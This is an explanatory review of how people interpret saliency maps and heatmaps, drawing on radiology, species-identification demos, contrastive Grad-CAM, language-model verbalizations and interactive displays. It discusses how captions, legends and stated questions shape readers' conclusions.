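*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) explains more carefully what its maps mean. It describes a model that drafts reports on X-rays and answers questions about them, released in July 2026 for research only because no regulator has cleared it for clinical use. The paper's readers are mainly people judging what the model can do, and its stated purpose is transparency and a preview of the model's abilities. It calls attention a "proxy" for location and warns that the maps show the regions the model attended to, "not a segmentation of the finding itself".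 This wording encourages a reading close to the intended one. However, the paper uses "attended" for maps made from gradients as well as those made from attention weights, so readers may not realise that these measure different things.

Mall and colleagues also reject exact overlap as a test of their maps. A common measure divides the area shared by the map and a radiologist's box by the total area the two cover. If the map marks 5 squares inside a box of 50, the result is only 0.1, although the map is in the right place. Mall and colleagues count such a map as a hit, and their hit rate was 78.7 per cent on X-rays of broken bones and 90.2 per cent on chest X-rays.

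The model answered correctly for 90.2 per cent of the bone X-rays but only 61.2 per cent of the chest X-rays. Even if every correct answer about a chest came with a well-placed map, another 29 per cent of the chest cases must have combined a well-placed map with a wrong answer, which is about three quarters of the wrong answers about chests. A radiologist who took a well-placed map as a sign of a correct answer would often have been misled.

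Mall and colleagues interpret the chest results as evidence that the model uses the relevant part of the image. The hit rate can't establish this, because it measures whether the map matches a radiologist's box, not whether that region affects the model's answer. A program that ignored the model and marked suspicious areas could also score well. Large boxes are also easier to hit by chance, and Mall and colleagues give no chance rate for comparison.

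Members of the public can try a heatmap in *Monkey Species Classifier*, a web demonstration that a single developer built to show interpretability. Visitors upload a photograph, and the model chooses one of ten species and shows a Grad-CAM map. The developer tells visitors that they can "verify the model is looking at the monkey's features" and not at the background. Colour on the background would be a useful warning, but the wording also encourages visitors to trust any label that comes with colour on the monkey. Someone who uploads a photograph of a species outside the ten will get a wrong label, quite possibly with a map that looks sensible.

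The team behind iNaturalist, an app for identifying wild plants and animals, anticipated this mistake. In the forum thread *Create computer vision model saliency maps*, a user asked for the maps, and a reply on behalf of the platform said the team had briefly tried them years earlier. One map had highlighted the exact part of a butterfly's wing that the model relied on. But the reply said the maps would have needed "a lot of thought in design and messaging", because people would have to understand that a model can focus on something specific and still be wrong. Another contributor looked at highlights on two bears and asked whether they would help anyone tell bear species apart.

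No published study seems to have measured how readers understood any of these displays, and documented examples of maps shown to patients are also hard to find. The nearest evidence from clinical practice is about whether professionals agreed with the maps. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), professionals trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with an AI's heatmaps 45.8 per cent of the time and agreed perfectly 22.2 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they may have understood the map and thought the model was using the wrong part of the image, or they may have expected the colours to outline the injury.

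Independent advice to doctors is more cautious than the sales material. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* (2024), a guide for clinicians, recommends treating saliency maps "merely as a sanity check to confirm the location".

### The question a map answers

The makers of a map rarely state which question it answers, and Elisha and colleagues think this leads people to misread it. They separate questions about one answer ("Why a husky?") from questions about a choice ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). They also separate fine questions, about a single class such as huskies, from coarse ones, about a group such as dogs. The two distinctions combine, so "Why a dog and not a cat?" is a coarse question about a choice.

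Software can compute a separate map for each question. For a choice between two classes, Elisha and colleagues adapt Grad-CAM by taking gradients of the difference between the two scores. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the map becomes

$$L=\sum_k\big(\alpha_k^{\text{husky}}-\alpha_k^{\text{shih-tzu}}\big)A^k$$

They skip the step that replaces negative totals with zero, because evidence for the shih-tzu matters here too. For a coarse question, they add up the scores for every class in the group and take gradients of that sum.

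Suppose a model can choose only between these two breeds and is given a photograph of a husky in the snow. The numbers in the table are invented. Its last three columns show three maps of the photograph, with each map's scores divided by that map's highest score.

| Part of the photograph | Score for husky | Score for shih-tzu | "Why a husky?" | "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" | "Why a dog?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
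| Muzzle | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Snow | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

A reader might see only the map for "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", without the question. The fur is red, the snow is nearly as strong and the muzzle has no colour. If the reader assumes that the map explains why the model saw a dog, they will conclude that the model ignores muzzles and recognises dogs by fur and snow. In fact, the muzzle counts most towards both breeds, which is why it can't separate them. A reader who wants to learn how huskies differ from shih-tzus can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If they see only the map for "Why a husky?", they will study the muzzle, which doesn't distinguish the two breeds.

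A teacher can prevent this by stating the question each map is meant to answer. Imageomics' *Finer-CAM*, a tutorial on a method for telling similar species apart, explains that the method is meant to show what makes one species different from another. Participants then run it beside ordinary Grad-CAM to see how the question changes the map. The chat display for Harrison.Rad 1.5 also shows the question. The same chest X-ray produces one map for "Is there a pneumothorax?", meaning air trapped outside the lung, and another for "Are there any rib fractures?", but radiologists still have to guess what alternative the model was comparing against.

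Little evidence supports this account of misreading. Elisha and colleagues tested their maps by covering the highlighted pixels and measuring how the models' outputs changed, without any human readers. They also assert that users seldom ask only "Why this class?", a claim that a survey could easily check.

### Maps put into words

Describing the map in sentences may help people who struggle with colours. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Saliency Map Verbalization* with two text classifiers, one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative and one that sorted news articles into four topics. In a later version of the paper, they tested the sentences on ten people. The participants had little or no experience of explanation methods, but all had a background in computational linguistics, so they were not typical lay readers.

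A program produced some sentences by filling templates with the highest-scoring words and phrases. GPT-3.5, a language model, generated others after receiving each word followed by its score, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". The researchers then deleted the classifier's answer from GPT-3.5's text, because participants had to guess it.

Any short description leaves out most of the words, so Feldhus and colleagues calculated how much of the map it covers. If *V* is the set of words it mentions and $s_i$ is the score of word *i*, then

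$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in V}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

The scores in the four-word example add up to 1.35, ignoring the minus sign. A sentence that mentions only "definitely" covers 0.75, or 56 per cent of the total. GPT-3.5's descriptions put less emphasis on the highest-scoring words, some of which would have seemed odd to a reader.

Participants saw each text with one kind of explanation, guessed the classifier's answer and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

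| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct guesses | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct guesses when the classifier was wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: correct guesses | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Correct guesses when the classifier was wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
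| Ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People rated GPT-3.5's text highest for both film reviews and news articles, but on the news articles they guessed slightly worse with it than with the heatmap. Even when they guessed wrong on the news, they gave the text 5.10 out of 7 for ease of understanding. The templates were a little easier than heatmaps for film reviews but not for news.

GPT-3.5's text seems to have helped participants with the film reviews, especially where the classifier had made a mistake, but this may not be because of the attribution scores. GPT-3.5 could also read the review, and it questioned some of the classifier's wrong answers without being asked. Participants could infer from such a remark that the classifier had probably chosen the other answer. Nobody guessed the classifier's answer without an explanation, so it is also unclear how much any of the formats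 helped.

The text GPT-3.5 wrote did not reliably describe the map. In one case, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". In a news example, it described "group" and "growth" as important, although their scores were among the lowest. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5 per cent of its explanations of film reviews, apparently because it confused a negative score with a negative review.

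Participants were unlikely to notice such errors, because readers who don't want the numbers won't check whether the summaries match them. Eight participants answered a questionnaire at the end, and on a five-point scale they gave summaries 4.75 for usefulness and numerical scores only 2.38. This is more evidence that people don't want exact values from a map, at least among people with this training.

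*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) adds text to the maps. The software finds the five filters in an image classifier that contributed most to its answer. For each filter, it makes a heatmap of the photograph being classified and collects other photographs to which the filter responds strongly. GPT-4o, a language model, names what those photographs have in common, explains how this relates to the highlighted area, and then writes a summary in everyday language.

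Twenty-one volunteers judged the results for eight photographs.

| Statement | Agreed | Not sure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description identifies the highlighted areas | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| The summary is helpful for understanding the prediction | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| The summary is more helpful than the separate descriptions | 33% | 35% | 33% |

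For the most important filter, 85 per cent of volunteers agreed that the description matched the highlighted area, compared with 52 to 58 per cent for the other four. Kůr and colleagues conclude that less important filters may clutter the explanation. They also describe the study as promising for building trust, but they did not ask the volunteers about trust. No volunteers saw the maps without the text, and none had to predict what the classifier would do, so the figures show only that most people found the text reasonable.

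A written explanation of a map can seem reasonable because the language model has added a reason that the map doesn't show. In one photograph of a cheeseburger, a filter that responds to wooden sticks highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o wrote that fries often accompany cheeseburgers and that this reinforced the classifier's confidence. That may be true, but the researchers would have needed to remove the fries and check whether the confidence fell.

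Precise figures in a sentence can also mislead, as full red can in a heatmap. GPT-4o's summary for a photograph of a lizard gives the five filters' influence as 40.62, 21.35, 21.29, 8.60 and 8.14 per cent. The network has hundreds of filters, but these five figures add up to exactly 100, so they seem to be shares of the five filters' combined influence. A lay reader would probably think that "lizards" accounted for 40.62 per cent of the whole decision.

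### Sliders, labels and edited birds

Readers who can explore a map may not need a description from someone else. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of a bird identification program to 24 people, whose knowledge of birds and machine learning varied. All were connected with a university or research institution. Each tried heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation, reading them for up to about two minutes and then naming the most and least important parts of the bird.

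Every kind of explanation came in a fixed version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider that showed more or less of the explanation. The second named a part of the bird when participants pointed at it. The third let them edit the bird with six menus, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the explanation and the predicted species changed.

People preferred the pointing labels to the fixed version. They also found it easier to connect the coloured areas to parts of the bird with the labels than with any other version. Twelve said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. Twelve people found the editing menus overwhelming, partly because six menus with two options each produce 64 possible birds, but 20 found them useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. In 61 of 72 trials, participants tested the model as a careful experimenter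 would, making one change at a time and undoing it before trying another.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. Panigrahi and colleagues report ratings and comments, but not how many people correctly named the important parts. The researchers also drew the explanations by hand to keep them comparable, so participants who felt they had learned the model's rules were learning about an invented model. The slider version of the heatmap also replaced the gradual colours with a plain mask, so the effect of the slider cannot be separated from that of the simpler picture.

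Editing lets readers test their beliefs about a model, which a fixed map can't do. But Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already thought. Readers who project their own reasons onto the model would be especially likely to stop once it does.

Extra information can also slow readers down without helping them. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced structured attention graphs, which show several combinations of image patches and the network's confidence when given only those patches. In its user study, participants had a tutorial first and could click on a possible answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the graphs improved people's understanding of the network but took 70 per cent more time than heatmaps. An earlier version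 took 140 per cent more time than having no explanation and did not improve performance. People had spent much of that time matching patches to the picture by eye, so the researchers redesigned the display to do this for them.

### Captions, legends and hidden uncertainty

None of these trials isolates the effect of a caption. The verbal descriptions replaced the map or added new claims to it, and the interactive displays changed the picture as well as the words. In 2022, Schuff and colleagues compared shading with bars and corrected colours, but did not compare different captions. No experiment seems to have changed only the caption, legend or stated purpose of a saliency map and then tested what people conclude from it.

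*Why do These Match?* (2019) reports a study in which people answered questions about the behaviour of models that judge whether images go together. With pictures of clothes, people answered less accurately when they saw saliency maps, yet all of them thought the maps had helped. They did best when a word naming the relevant attribute accompanied the map, although they did not rate this combination the most useful. With pictures of animals, people did best with the word alone.

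The choice of word also mattered. For the animal images, 87.5 per cent of people found the words useful when the researchers had selected them to explain the match, compared with 69.2 per cent when the words named the image's most likely attribute. So the benefit probably came from learning why a region mattered, which a heatmap can't show. A caption that only explained the colours might help less.

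Readers ask for legends. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), some participants wanted the maps to include confidence levels, and one wrote that "scales should be provided for the healthy and disease segments". This person seems to have thought the colours separated healthy tissue from diseased tissue. If so, a numerical scale would have made the mistake look more exact. A legend therefore needs a label for what the colours measure.

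Researchers could test captions with a design that Alqaraawi and colleagues used in 2020. Their four groups saw saliency maps, a chart of the model's ten highest scores, both, or neither, which let them study each addition alone and in combination. In a test of the mole app, everyone could see the same map, with or without a colour key and with or without the sentence "The colours show what the model used, not where the disease is." Participants could then outline the diseased tissue and estimate the chance of melanoma. If the sentence works, the outlines drawn by people who read it should follow the red less closely.

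Short captions and simple pictures suit people who want an answer at a glance, but they can hide uncertainty. Reducing a heatmap to a plain mask hides which of the marked areas scored highest and which only just passed the cut-off. This matters because people use gradual colours. The mask removes no information about the model's confidence, though, because an ordinary heatmap doesn't show it.

Surgeons noticed this gap in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. They compared several displays and gave the saliency map the lowest average satisfaction score. One surgeon complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". They felt that the saliency map, compared with maps of the AI's certainty, concentrated on obvious anatomy and showed too little of the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous.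 A more detailed saliency map would not have helped these surgeons, because they needed to know how confident the AI was.

Designers can show confidence separately, as Mall and colleagues do with the labels HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW. They calculate the confidence value behind each label partly from how concentrated the model's attention is. Some tokens receive a lot of attention whatever their content, which inflates this value, so the display also shows a corrected one. For an X-ray of a lung tumour, the correction lowered the confidence from 0.81 to 0.79. A doctor would lose little information by seeing one label instead of those two numbers.

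But the model's confidence may be misplaced, and the reader can't tell this from either the simple version or the detailed one. Mall and colleagues gave their model an artificial X-ray of a chest with an apple in it. The model reported a breast implant with high confidence and did not change its answer when they challenged it. The heatmap correctly showed that the apple had prompted the answer. They warn that high confidence does not guarantee a correct answer, and their own system tries to reject images unlike those in the model's training data before anyone sees a result.
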